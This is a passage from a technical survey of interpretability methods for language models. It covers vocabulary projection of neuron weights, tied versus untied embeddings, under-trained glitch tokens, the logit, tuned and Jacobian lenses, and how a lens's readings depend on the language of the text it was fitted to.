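Two further experiments compared different models. In the first, the weights of separately trained copies of BERT, an older language model, matched layer by layer when projected into vocabulary space, whereas the raw weights showed no pattern. The second used the embedding matrices to carry states from one GPT-2 into the last layers of another. In 3 of 11 attempts, this produced a classifier with about 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. These results suggest that token vectors are a useful common reference for comparing models. They are weaker evidence on whether the top 50 tokens describe a neuron, since both experiments used scores for the whole vocabulary.

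The larger limitation is that GPT-2 has tied embeddings. Its e_t and u_t are the same vector, so experiments on it can't show which of the two matrices suits which weights.

### Tied and untied models

Tying saves parameters, which matters most in small models. The two matrices make up 73% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million, but only 9% at 2.8 billion. In *Leviathan* (2026), an untied model at the 400-million-parameter scale predicted text slightly worse than a tied one, despite having 50% more parameters. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 tie their embeddings, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 don't. Both designs will probably remain in use for some time.

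When a model learns its embedding and unembedding matrices separately, a token's vectors in the two matrices end up pointing in different directions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared these vectors in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal. A vector pointing along the embedding of "dog" would therefore give "dog" a score near zero when projected through the unembedding matrix. The embedding of "dog" helps the model predict what follows "dog", which is rarely "dog" again, so the low score is not a defect.

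In a tied model, the same vector would give "dog" a high score. The list is easier to read, but it can't show whether the vector represents "the current word is dog" or "the next word is dog". If the current token is "dog", an early neuron that writes the opposite of its embedding might seem to suppress "dog" as a prediction, when it is only removing the input embedding.

### Which role shapes a shared matrix

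Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied models with similar untied ones to see whether a tied matrix looks more like an input matrix or an output matrix. The closest pair was two versions of OLMo-1B with the same core architecture, trained on different versions of one dataset. The other pairs were GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied), and Qwen3-4B (tied) with Qwen3-8B (untied).

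Coordinates from separate training runs aren't directly comparable, so the researchers fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other and then measured the average cosine similarity between matching tokens. They also measured how many of each token's ten nearest neighbors the two matrices share, a comparison that doesn't require a map.

| Matrices compared | Cosine, OLMo | Cosine, GPT-Neo and Pythia | Shared neighbors, OLMo | Shared neighbors, Qwen3 | Shared neighbors, GPT-Neo and Pythia |
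|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied and untied output | 0.719 | 0.637 | 73% | 71% | 41% |
| Tied and untied input | 0.525 | 0.507 | 50% | 37% | 37% |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.574 | 0.518 | 46% | 37% | 61% |

In every pair, the tied matrix is closer to the output matrix than to the input matrix. The evidence is strong for OLMo and Qwen3 but weaker for GPT-Neo and Pythia, where the gap in shared neighbors is only four points. Pythia's two matrices share more neighbors with each other than either shares with GPT-Neo's, so differences between the models may matter more than tying in that pair.

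The bottom row also helps explain what goes wrong in untied models. The average cosine between OLMo's input and output vectors is 0.012 without a map and 0.574 with one. The two matrices organize the tokens in partly similar ways but use different coordinates, and vocabulary projection does not map between them.

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the output bias to training. In the first 20,000 steps of training the untied OLMo-1B, the output matrix changed much more (a cosine similarity of 0.56 with its initial state) than the input matrix did (0.87). When they trained a tied version, about 70% of the gradient, which determines how the weights are updated, came from the output side during the first 1,000 steps.

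To test whether this imbalance causes the bias, they multiplied the input side's gradient by five and trained for 10,000 steps. The matrix moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly:

| Similarity of the tied matrix to | Normal training | Input gradient × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untied input matrix | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Untied output matrix | 0.384 | 0.369 |

Their conclusion that the gradient balance determines which role dominates is too strong for the numbers. If the input side normally supplies 30% of the gradient, multiplying it by five should raise its share to about 68%, yet the shared matrix remained much more like an output matrix. Something else must contribute, possibly the fact that the output side adjusts every token's row at every step, while the input side adjusts only the rows of tokens in the current text. The experiment also used only one run per setting, and the altered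 model was no better overall on standard tests.

Lopardo and colleagues also claim that tying makes early layers less useful. They used the tuned lens, which fits a correction for each layer, to predict the model's final output from its earlier states. At the input layer, the error was 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 in the untied one. It was about 17 in GPT-Neo, which is tied, and 7 in Pythia, which is untied, and 25 and 12 in the tied and untied Qwen3 models. If the error takes the final output as its reference, as is usual, a lens that gave every token the same probability would be off by at most about 16 bits in GPT-Neo and 17 in Qwen3. The lenses for those tied models therefore did worse than a uniform guess, which suggests poor fitting more than missing information. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may make up for the difference.

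### Which layers to project

In a tied model, the unembedding matrix also contains the vectors that the first layers receive, so projecting an early neuron's input vector through that matrix compares the neuron with its real inputs, unlike in an untied model. This is why Avrahamy and colleagues ran their main ROTATE tests on layer 4 of Gemma-2, which is tied, but only on middle-to-late layers of Llama-3.1, which is untied.

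The method still works to some extent in the early layers of an untied model. In a later test on layer 4 of Llama-3.1, completeness was 41%, lower than in layer 18 but about twice what guessing would give. Reading the same Llama neurons through the embedding matrix, to see whether the score improves, would test the role of tying more directly.

Tying helps only with input vectors. It does nothing to stop later layers from changing or erasing what an early neuron writes.

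### Long rows and high scores

Choosing the right matrix doesn't settle the ranking, because a dot product depends on a row's length as well as its direction. Suppose the toy model from the first section, with the output vector w = (1, 0.2), has a fourth token that hardly ever appeared in training and ended up with a long row:

| Token | Unembedding row | Score w · u | Cosine with w |
|---|---|---|---|
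| under-trained token | (3, −1) | 2.8 | 0.87 |
| dog | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| cat | (1.8, 0.4) | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| run | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The under-trained token tops the list, although its direction matches the neuron's less well than those of "dog" and "cat" do. Its score is correct, because the neuron does raise its logit the most. But suppose the rest of the residual stream holds that token's logit 10 below the others, which are equal. An activation of one then raises the token's probability from 0.0015% to about 0.005%, so the model will still almost never write it, while the probability of "dog" rises from 33% to 48%.

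*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that many of GPT-2's longest unembedding rows belong to rare tokens, including known glitch tokens. GPT-2's final normalization also adds a learned bias β, which changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, β · u_t, in any text. This term tended to be more negative for longer rows. Tokens with long rows can therefore score highly for a neuron and still be very unlikely as output.

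In some models, rare tokens don't have long rows. Lopardo and colleagues found that early in training, row length in the tied OLMo-1B increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then declined at higher frequencies. In their study of byte tokens, Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between token frequency and output row length in Qwen3.8-27B. It would make sense to check each model's row lengths before reading its lists.

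Ranking by cosine compares only direction, so it can rank tokens with short vectors too highly. A token at (0.1, 0.02) would have a cosine of 1 with w, although the neuron would raise its logit by only 0.1. The dot product is the better choice for output vectors because it measures the change in the logit.

For input vectors in the first layer, something closer to cosine is better. The model normalizes the residual stream before the MLP block reads it. If attention adds nothing and the model uses RMSNorm, the dot product that the neuron computes for token t is

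(w_in · Γ₁e_t) / r_t

where Γ₁ is the gain of that layer's own normalization and r_t is proportional to the length of e_t. The length of e_t cancels out. On the output side, one r applies to the whole vocabulary and the length of u_t stays in the score. A researcher who uses plain dot products for both kinds of vector will therefore overrate tokens with long embeddings on the input side.

### Finding under-trained tokens

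Under-trained tokens arise mainly because developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, often on different text. A username that was common in the tokenizer's data can get its own token and then almost never appear in the model's data. BPE also keeps the intermediate pieces it used to build longer tokens, even if those pieces never occur alone.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a method that uses a model's weights to find under-trained tokens, such as the notorious " SolidGoldMagikarp". In an untied model, an embedding row with an unusually small norm indicates such a token. The tokens for the 13 bytes that never appear in valid UTF-8 text are examples.

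A tied model needs another indicator, because training changes a token's row through the output side even when the token never appears. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that weren't the right answer. Tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of known unused tokens to get a reference vector u_ref, then computed

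C_t = 1 − (u_t · u_ref) / (|u_t| |u_ref|)

A small C_t means token t points the same way as the unused tokens. The most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary was then tested by prompting the model to repeat each token. A token counted as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%.

| Model | Under-trained tokens confirmed | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 639 |
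| Llama-3-8B | 556 | 2,540 |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 5,117 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 | 2,966 |

Such tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the indicators correlated closely with how often each token appeared in that data. Running the prompts on only the top 2% of OLMo's vocabulary confirmed 175 tokens, and running them on all of it confirmed 191, so the shortcut missed few.

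Later detectors look for other signs of glitch tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchHunter, which searches for dense clusters of token embeddings, and GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. *GlitchPatch* (2026) tests whether a model can repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. These behavioral tests find tokens that cause trouble as input, but the unembedding rows of those tokens may not distort a neuron's token list.

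Methods that search for extreme scores are especially vulnerable to differences in row length. A row twice as long as the others gets twice the score at the same angle to a vector, and it counts about 16 times as much toward kurtosis, which uses fourth powers. ROTATE therefore has to exclude under-trained tokens.

The shared direction makes this worse, because a vector aligned with it promotes many unused tokens together. The most extreme case is MiniCPM5-2B, where Zhang and colleagues found 478 reserved tokens with identical output rows. Each neuron scores them all equally, so if one ranked first, they would fill a top-50 list. Excluding known unused tokens before ranking avoids this and is easy to do.

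### What normalization changes

Dar and colleagues justify leaving out normalization on the grounds that it changes only a vector's magnitude. That is true of the division by r but not of the other steps. With LayerNorm, a neuron with activation a contributes

a ((w − w̄1) · Γu_t) / r

to the logit of token t, where w̄ is the mean of w's entries and 1 is a vector of ones. Subtracting the mean removes part of w, and the gain Γ stretches some dimensions more than others. Both steps can reorder the tokens, as the gain did in the first section's toy example. The change was modest in Geva and colleagues' GPT-2 lists, but it is easy to avoid by using the full expression. The learned bias β doesn't appear in the neuron's contribution because its effect on each token is the same whatever the neuron does.

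Adding the same vector c to every unembedding row, on the other hand, changes nothing about the output. Each token's logit changes by the same amount, x · Γc / r (plus a constant from β if there is one), and softmax ignores a shift that all tokens share. A neuron's ranking stays the same too, since all its scores shift equally. But the cosines change. This is what happens in the toy model with c = (0, 2):

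| Token | Score before | Score after | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under-trained token | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| dog | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| cat | 1.88 | 2.28 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| run | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The under-trained token moves from third place to first by cosine, although the two versions of the model would produce exactly the same text. So a cosine ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice of origin. Subtracting the average row removes the effect of c, and it seems sensible to do this before computing any cosine with unembedding rows. In a tied model, adding c would also change the inputs and therefore the model's behavior, but we can still subtract the average row when reading a neuron.

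Land and Bartolo encountered this problem with Gemma, whose rows all point in very similar directions. They tried subtracting the average row before searching for under-trained tokens. This raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310 in Gemma 2B, but lowered it from 306 to 302 in Command R. The correction makes little difference to their method, perhaps because unused tokens are easy to distinguish with or without it.

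### Do these effects differ between scripts?

Row length probably distorts top-token lists more in some scripts than in others, but this appears to be untested, and the available evidence is indirect.

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in many scripts. Gemma has a single token for हिंदीखरीदारी ("Hindi" and "shopping" run together), Qwen has one for the Korean syllable 읤, which normal text never uses, and a Japanese version of Mistral has one for 稲田大学, the name of Waseda University without its first character. These tokens could mislead a reader more than gibberish would, because someone who saw हिंदीखरीदारी at the top of a Gemma neuron's list could reasonably conclude that the neuron was about shopping.

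These examples don't give a rate of under-trained tokens for each script. The researchers chose some of them because they were striking, and many of the others are English words or pieces of code. The researchers also excluded tokens that hold only part of a character, which leaves out the fragments that matter most for poorly covered scripts. Their repetition test may overcount non-English tokens, because some models translated a word into English instead of repeating it.

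The tokenizer's design matters as well as the script. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers for Indian languages in models based on Llama-3.2-1B. They shared 90% of their vocabulary, but one filled the remaining 10% with more word pieces, while the other allowed entries that span several words. The tokenizer with multi-word entries produced far fewer apparent glitch tokens, although both were trained on the same text.

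Even the direction of the distortion may vary between models. In GPT-2, long rows would push rare tokens up the list. Among the non-ASCII byte tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, Zhang and colleagues found that rarer bytes tend to have shorter output rows (a correlation of 0.55 between frequency and length), which would push them down. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the correlation was only 0.06. A script that depends on rare bytes could therefore be underrepresented in one model's lists but not in another's, even if the neurons in both models treated it the same way.

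## Lenses fitted to text and what they depend on

Even with the right matrix and normalization, a vector from an early or middle layer is hard to read, because later layers change the residual stream before the model scores any tokens. Fitted lenses are meant to account for those changes by adding a map, estimated from a collection of text, between the vector and the unembedding matrix. This makes middle layers much easier to read, but the reading then depends on that text as well as on the model.

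### Why raw projection fails in earlier layers

The final residual-stream vector is the state after layer ℓ plus everything the later layers add:

h_final = h_ℓ + (outputs of layers ℓ + 1 to L)

The logit lens drops the second term. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that setting the later outputs to zero in this way is somewhat arbitrary. If those outputs have a large average, the final normalization and the unembedding matrix were not trained on states without it, and the lens may produce nonsense.

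The coordinates also drift from layer to layer. A few dimensions of the residual stream have very high variance, and they are spread unevenly across layers. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from then on. Even after Belrose and colleagues removed them, the variances and correlations kept changing with depth.

This problem is worse in some models than in others. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on one example text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the current input token in more than half the layers.

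Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the lens favors some tokens regardless of context. They averaged each token's probability over a large text, once for the lens (q) and once for the model's final output (p), and computed the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

bias = Σ p(v) log₂ (p(v) / q(v))

Errors that vary randomly between contexts would largely cancel in the averages, so the remaining error is systematic. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, meaning that the lens gave the tokens the model uses about 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability they should have had, on a weighted geometric average. By the same measure, Pythia-160M was only 0.0068 bits from Pythia-12B, a model 75 times its size.

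### The tuned lens

The tuned lens fixes both problems with one learned map per layer:

tuned_ℓ(h) = softmax(U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ converts the state to the final layer's coordinates, and the vector b_ℓ stands in for the average output of the skipped layers. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction at the same position. Each map starts as the identity and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or about 66 million tokens in all.

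The bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B became much smaller. Perplexity fell for every model tested, up to 20 billion parameters. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighboring layers with a modest loss. Maps trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from it.

Belrose and colleagues then checked whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They looked for directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, removed the same directions from the model's state, and compared the effects. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens isn't relying on irrelevant features, but it doesn't show that the top tokens describe what the layer is computing, because a direction can affect the final answer in many ways.

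Results also depend on how well the lens was fitted. According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes the publicly released lenses as severely undertrained and reports much closer fits with a different optimizer. Results based on the released lenses may therefore understate what a well-trained tuned lens can do.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026, starts from a different question. Instead of predicting the final output from a state, it estimates how the final output would change if the state changed slightly. A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. Here, each entry measures how much one coordinate of the final state moves when one coordinate of the earlier state does. The lens averages these matrices:

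J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average runs over positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text resembling the model's training data. The reading is

lens_ℓ(h) = softmax(U norm(J_ℓ h))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the top tokens are words the state makes the model more likely to write next or later.

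Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that a lens fitted on only ten passages beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts, and that fitting on more text brought modest improvements. Their default version for this model stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

### Applying it to a neuron

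The derivation arguably suits neurons better than states. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, and a whole state isn't a small change to itself. A neuron's contribution a·w, however, really is something added to the state, and usually a small part of it. To first order, it changes the final state by a·J_ℓw on average, so the neuron's static score for token t becomes

J_ℓw · Γu_t = w · (J_ℓᵀΓu_t)

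The right-hand side uses Gong and colleagues' form, which gives each token its own direction at each layer, J_ℓᵀΓu_t. A researcher can compute these directions once, then rank the tokens for any neuron in that layer with dot products, as in plain projection.

In the toy model from the first section, the output vector w = (1, 0.2) had "dog" at the top of its list. Suppose that later layers swap the two coordinates on average. Then J_ℓw = (0.2, 1). The scores become 0.4 for "dog", 0.76 for "cat" and 2.0 for "run", so the neuron mainly promotes "run", even though it first looked like an animal neuron.

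A tuned lens can be used in the same way. Adding a·w to the state changes the transformed state by a·A_ℓw, and b_ℓ cancels because it is the same with and without the neuron.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to fixed directions like this and reports both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Reporting both is also good practice for gated neurons, since their activations can be negative.

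Gurnee and colleagues give examples from a transcoder, a separate network that imitates an MLP layer using units that fire less often. One unit's input vector has "water", "água" and "eau" among its top tokens, along with common French words such as "avec" and "dans". Its output vector promotes "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea". The unit seems to combine the concept of water with a French context and start the French word for it. Another unit responds to "game" and "play" in a French context and promotes "j", the first letter of "jeu", in Latin, Cyrillic, Japanese, Devanagari and Arabic scripts.

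Using J_ℓ to read input vectors is less justified. J_ℓ describes what a direction would make the model write, while an input vector determines what the neuron responds to. The two should match only where the model uses the same direction to store a concept and to retrieve it.

These are selected examples, and most directions are less readable. When Gurnee and colleagues projected sparse-autoencoder directions through the lens, at most about 15% in any layer had sharply peaked token scores, excluding those that promote the next word. They also compared each neuron's weight vector with equal numbers of token directions from the lens and neurons from a neighboring layer. The closest match was a token direction for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60% to 65% in the middle ones. A neuron whose closest match is a token direction may still have an unreadable list, but the increase suggests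 that the lens is much more useful in the middle of the network than at the start.

### How the lenses compare

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map applied to a state | None | A_ℓh + b_ℓ | J_ℓh |
| Map applied to a neuron's output vector | None | A_ℓw | J_ℓw |
| What the map captures | – | The model's final prediction | The average effect of small changes |
| Text used in the original papers | None | About 66 million tokens | 128,000 tokens |

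Gurnee and colleagues object to the tuned lens mainly because it tends to "skip ahead" to the output. In one of their prompts, the model must identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments like "vah" below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward, with "Mars" appearing only at lower ranks.

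This follows from how the tuned lens is trained. If a state contains both "Mars" and "color", the best guess at the final output is "red", and the training rewards a map that predicts "red" from that state. The Jacobian lens averages over ordinary text, where few passages are about the color of a planet. In most passages, a slightly stronger representation of Mars presumably makes the model more likely to write "Mars".

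For a larger comparison, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked that concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations but substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last and found almost none of the concepts in the association and poetry sets, where the next token was a period or a line break.

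The test favors lenses that don't predict the output, since it excludes cases where the right reading is the output. The order reversed on the tuned lens's own measure, which is agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Which lens is better depends on whether a researcher wants to know what the model is about to output or what intermediate results it has computed.

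Interventions give the Jacobian lens stronger support. On the multi-step facts, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens, in models of three sizes.

In roughly the first third of the network, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings. The tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity there, and its advantage over the logit lens came nearly entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input at these depths, but an undertrained lens could look the same, because standard training starts from the identity. Either way, such a lens would give an early neuron nearly the same top-token list as the logit lens,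 because its matrix is almost the identity and the list doesn't use b_ℓ.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early tuned-lens predictions are mostly very common words. To test whether the training objective was responsible, the researchers trained new lenses that ignored errors on the word "the". "The" remained the second most common top prediction in early layers, and they concluded that early states do contain information about frequent tokens. But the test doesn't rule out b_ℓ as the source of these predictions, because a constant vector that promotes other common words might promote "the" as well.

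### The swap experiment

In their best-known experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model was going to answer "soccer", they exchanged the amounts of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions in its state at every position. With v_s and v_t for the two directions, V for the matrix that has them as columns, and V† for its pseudoinverse, the steps are

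c = V†h, then h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The two numbers in c measure how much of each direction the state contains. Swapping them leaves the part of the state perpendicular to both directions unchanged. The new item was always outside the model's ten most likely answers before the swap, and it reached the top five in 88% of trials afterward.

This is unsurprising, since the lens defines these directions by their effect on what the model writes. The researchers therefore built a separate vector for each concept. They recorded the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into the part that a sum of 16 lens directions could reproduce, which they call the J-space component, and the remainder.

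| What they swapped | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance, so a small part of the representation seems to have most of the effect when the model names the concept. However, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, and in the original vectors the J-space component is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that the component has far more effect for its length, but not that it has more effect than the remainder in normal operation.

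Swaps are more informative when the model has to use a concept rather than just name it. When the researchers swapped one country for another in questions about countries, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 cases. For questions about numbers, it did so in none of 48 at the standard strength. Doubling the strength often produced the expected answer where the standard swap had failed.

The lens has directions only for concepts that have their own token. The template lens and Concept Lens, described earlier, are meant to remove this limit.

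### What the averaging favors

The contrast between predicting the output and measuring effects is less clear-cut than it sounds. For a variable x with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, mean μ and covariance Σ, a result called Stein's lemma states that

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is the average derivative of a function g, which the Jacobian lens computes. The right side is the slope of the best straight-line fit to g. So if states were normally distributed and the output depended only on the state being read, averaging derivatives and fitting a linear regression would give the same map. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses an argument of this type to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and also works out the errors when the assumptions fail.

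Both assumptions fail. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that hidden states are far from normally distributed, with a few extreme values far larger than the rest. The output also depends on states at other positions. A regression attributes to the state being read the effects of whatever tends to accompany it elsewhere in the text, while a derivative holds the other positions fixed.

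Ostrow and colleagues offer a different account. They also warn that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them. For a direction v of length one, they factor the strength of the averaged response into three parts:

|J_ℓ v| = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final state. The other factors run from 0 to 1. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is high if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next. Context coherence, ρ_c, is high if the effect is similar in different texts. Suppose a push along v moves the final state in one direction in half of all texts and equally far in the opposite direction in the other half. Then ρ_c is zero and the lens gives no response, even if the push has a large effect in every text.

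In four open models, the lens's strongest directions scored higher than random ones on all three measures. The researchers also trained small transformers on artificial sequences whose hidden variables they controlled. When they varied only the size of the variables' effects, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every training run. When they varied only how steady the effects were across tokens, it did so in all but one run at one of the two layers. They tested the open models with a single fitting dataset and at one layer each, so it is less certain that the theory fits large models.

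If the theory is right, the lens will give weak readings for neurons whose effects depend heavily on context or last for only one token, as grammatical effects often do. A weak reading therefore doesn't mean a neuron has little influence. The choice of texts to average over also matters, because a direction can have consistent effects within one language and different effects in another.

### One state, two languages

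Gurnee and colleagues tried several variations on their fitting text, such as skipping the first tokens of each passage, and none made a meaningful difference. The examples they give don't include changing the language. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the language of the fitting text and found that the top tokens changed too. They call this dependence on the fitting text "corpus conditionality".

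The main example is a Chinese prompt stating that the capital of China is Beijing and asking for the capital of the UK. Two Jacobian lenses gave different outputs for the same layer 26 state of Qwen3.5-9B on this prompt. The lens fitted to English text gave "London", and the one fitted to Chinese text gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for London.

For the full experiment, they fitted each lens to 100 web texts in one language and read the last position of 80 prompts (90 for the comparison of English and German) at four layers. On Ministral-3-8B, they also fitted a second lens in each language to different texts, to see how much the readings vary by chance. They included a ridge lens, a linear regression related to the tuned lens. Each cell below lists the four layers from earliest to latest.

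| Lenses compared | Different top tokens | Same dominant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese | 100%, 85%, 66%, 64% | 44%, 78%, 76%, 66% |
| Ministral, English and English | 8%, 1%, 1%, 4% | 96%, 98%, 98%, 99% |
| Ministral, Chinese and Chinese | 10%, 6%, 2%, 5% | 84%, 95%, 99%, 99% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80%, 66%, 51%, 62% | 26%, 70%, 75%, 70% |
| Qwen, English and German | 80%, 78%, 50%, 29% | 36%, 63%, 81%, 80% |
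| Qwen, English and Chinese (ridge) | 91%, 94%, 78%, 24% | 11%, 40%, 60%, 72% |

The Ministral rows are the strongest evidence that a lens depends on the language of the text it was fitted to. Lenses fitted to different languages disagreed on 64% to 100% of prompts, while lenses fitted to different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%. Qwen has no same-language comparison, so it is harder to tell how much of its 51% to 80% disagreement is due to chance. But the rates hardly changed when He and colleagues used 300 texts per lens, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation.

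The German result held after the researchers excluded words that look alike in English and German, which shows that the effect isn't limited to languages with different scripts. The ridge result shows that the effect isn't specific to derivatives. With the English text held fixed, the Jacobian and ridge lenses disagreed with each other on 49% to 92% of prompts, so in practice they are far from the equivalence that Stein's lemma would give.

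These rates cover only the top token in each list. "London" and 伦敦 could be the top two tokens for both lenses in opposite order, and someone who read the top 25 would then see little difference. But many researchers draw conclusions from the top token, or from the language of most tokens. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script among the top tokens across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This happened less often with 300 texts, and never for control prompts whose answers are digits or names written the same way in both languages. The language of a fitted lens's tokens is therefore weak evidence about the language of the computation (discussed in a later section).

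This probably happens because later layers turn a concept into a word in the text's language. In English text, strengthening the representation of London makes "London" more likely, and in Chinese text it makes 伦敦 more likely. Each lens averages over conversions into one language.

A mixed corpus wouldn't make the lens neutral. Because J_ℓ is an average, a lens fitted to a mixture in which a share p of the text is Chinese is simply

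J_mixed = (1 − p) J_English + p J_Chinese

As p increases, the top token for the example prompt must change from "London" to 伦敦 at some point, possibly with another token in between. No value of p is obviously right. Matching the model's training data is a natural choice, but for many models that would mean using mostly English text.

The issue also arose earlier, when Belrose and colleagues fitted their lens for BLOOM, a multilingual model, to the mostly English Pile because BLOOM's own validation data wasn't public.

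The fitting language should affect neuron readings as well, although He and colleagues tested only states. If J_English and J_Chinese send the same state to different words, they can do the same to a neuron's output vector. Plain projection has no fitting corpus, so it avoids this problem and is a useful check in late layers. In middle layers, a researcher can fit lenses in two or more languages and report all the readings. Fitting each lens on 100 texts took He and colleagues about 11 GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model.

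### Comparing features instead of tokens

Sparse Readout Prism, He and colleagues' proposed remedy, leaves the lens unchanged and explains its scores in terms of something that tokens share. "London" and 伦敦 have separate rows in the unembedding matrix, but the rows may have a common component. To find such components, the method trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves:

u_t = μ + Σ z_t,i d_i + e_t

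Here μ is the average row, each d_i is a feature direction that many tokens can share, z_t,i is the amount of feature i in token t's row, and e_t is whatever remains unexplained. At most 128 or 256 features are active in any row. If h̃ is the state after the lens's map and the normalization, the token's score is

h̃ · u_t = h̃ · μ + Σ z_t,i (h̃ · d_i) + h̃ · e_t

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the score. In Qwen3.5-2B, for a prompt about a programmer filing a report, "bug" scored 20.37 higher than "insect". Feature contributions to that difference added up to 20.43, with the largest coming from features related to software defects, leaving −0.06 unexplained.

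This also helps separate the different senses of a word, which a token list can't do. On a standard test of word senses, the contributions of eight features per sense identified the right sense about 90% of the time in Qwen3.5-2B. When the researchers shuffled the sense labels used to choose the features, accuracy was 41%.

To compare two lenses, He and colleagues looked at each lens's dominant feature, the one with the largest contribution, positive or negative, to that lens's top token. The dominant feature was the same for "London" and 伦敦. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had the same dominant feature on 75% of prompts, although they had different top tokens on 51%.

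The 75% includes prompts where the lenses agreed on the token. Those make up at most 49% of prompts, so the lenses must have shared a dominant feature on at least half of the prompts where their tokens differed. Over all four layers, they shared one in 44% of such cases for Qwen and 60% to 61% for Ministral, so the method reconciles about half of the disagreements.

The full set of feature contributions suggests that a shared dominant feature reflects the specific concept rather than something generic, such as capitalization. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, English and Chinese lenses averaged about 0.70 for the same prompt, while different concepts from the same type of task scored below 0.10. But same-language lenses on Ministral scored 0.98 to 0.99, so looking at features reduces the dependence on the fitting text but does not remove it.

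The features also depend on the autoencoder's size, its sparsity limit and even its random starting point, and a single feature in one dictionary may correspond to several in another. He and colleagues took groups of tokens that two dictionaries agreed on and checked how many a newly trained dictionary would find. It found 72% to 75%, compared with 43% to 49% for a simple nearest-neighbor method. Two dictionaries can therefore give the same total score but divide it differently among their features, so "the same dominant feature" is well defined only within one dictionary.

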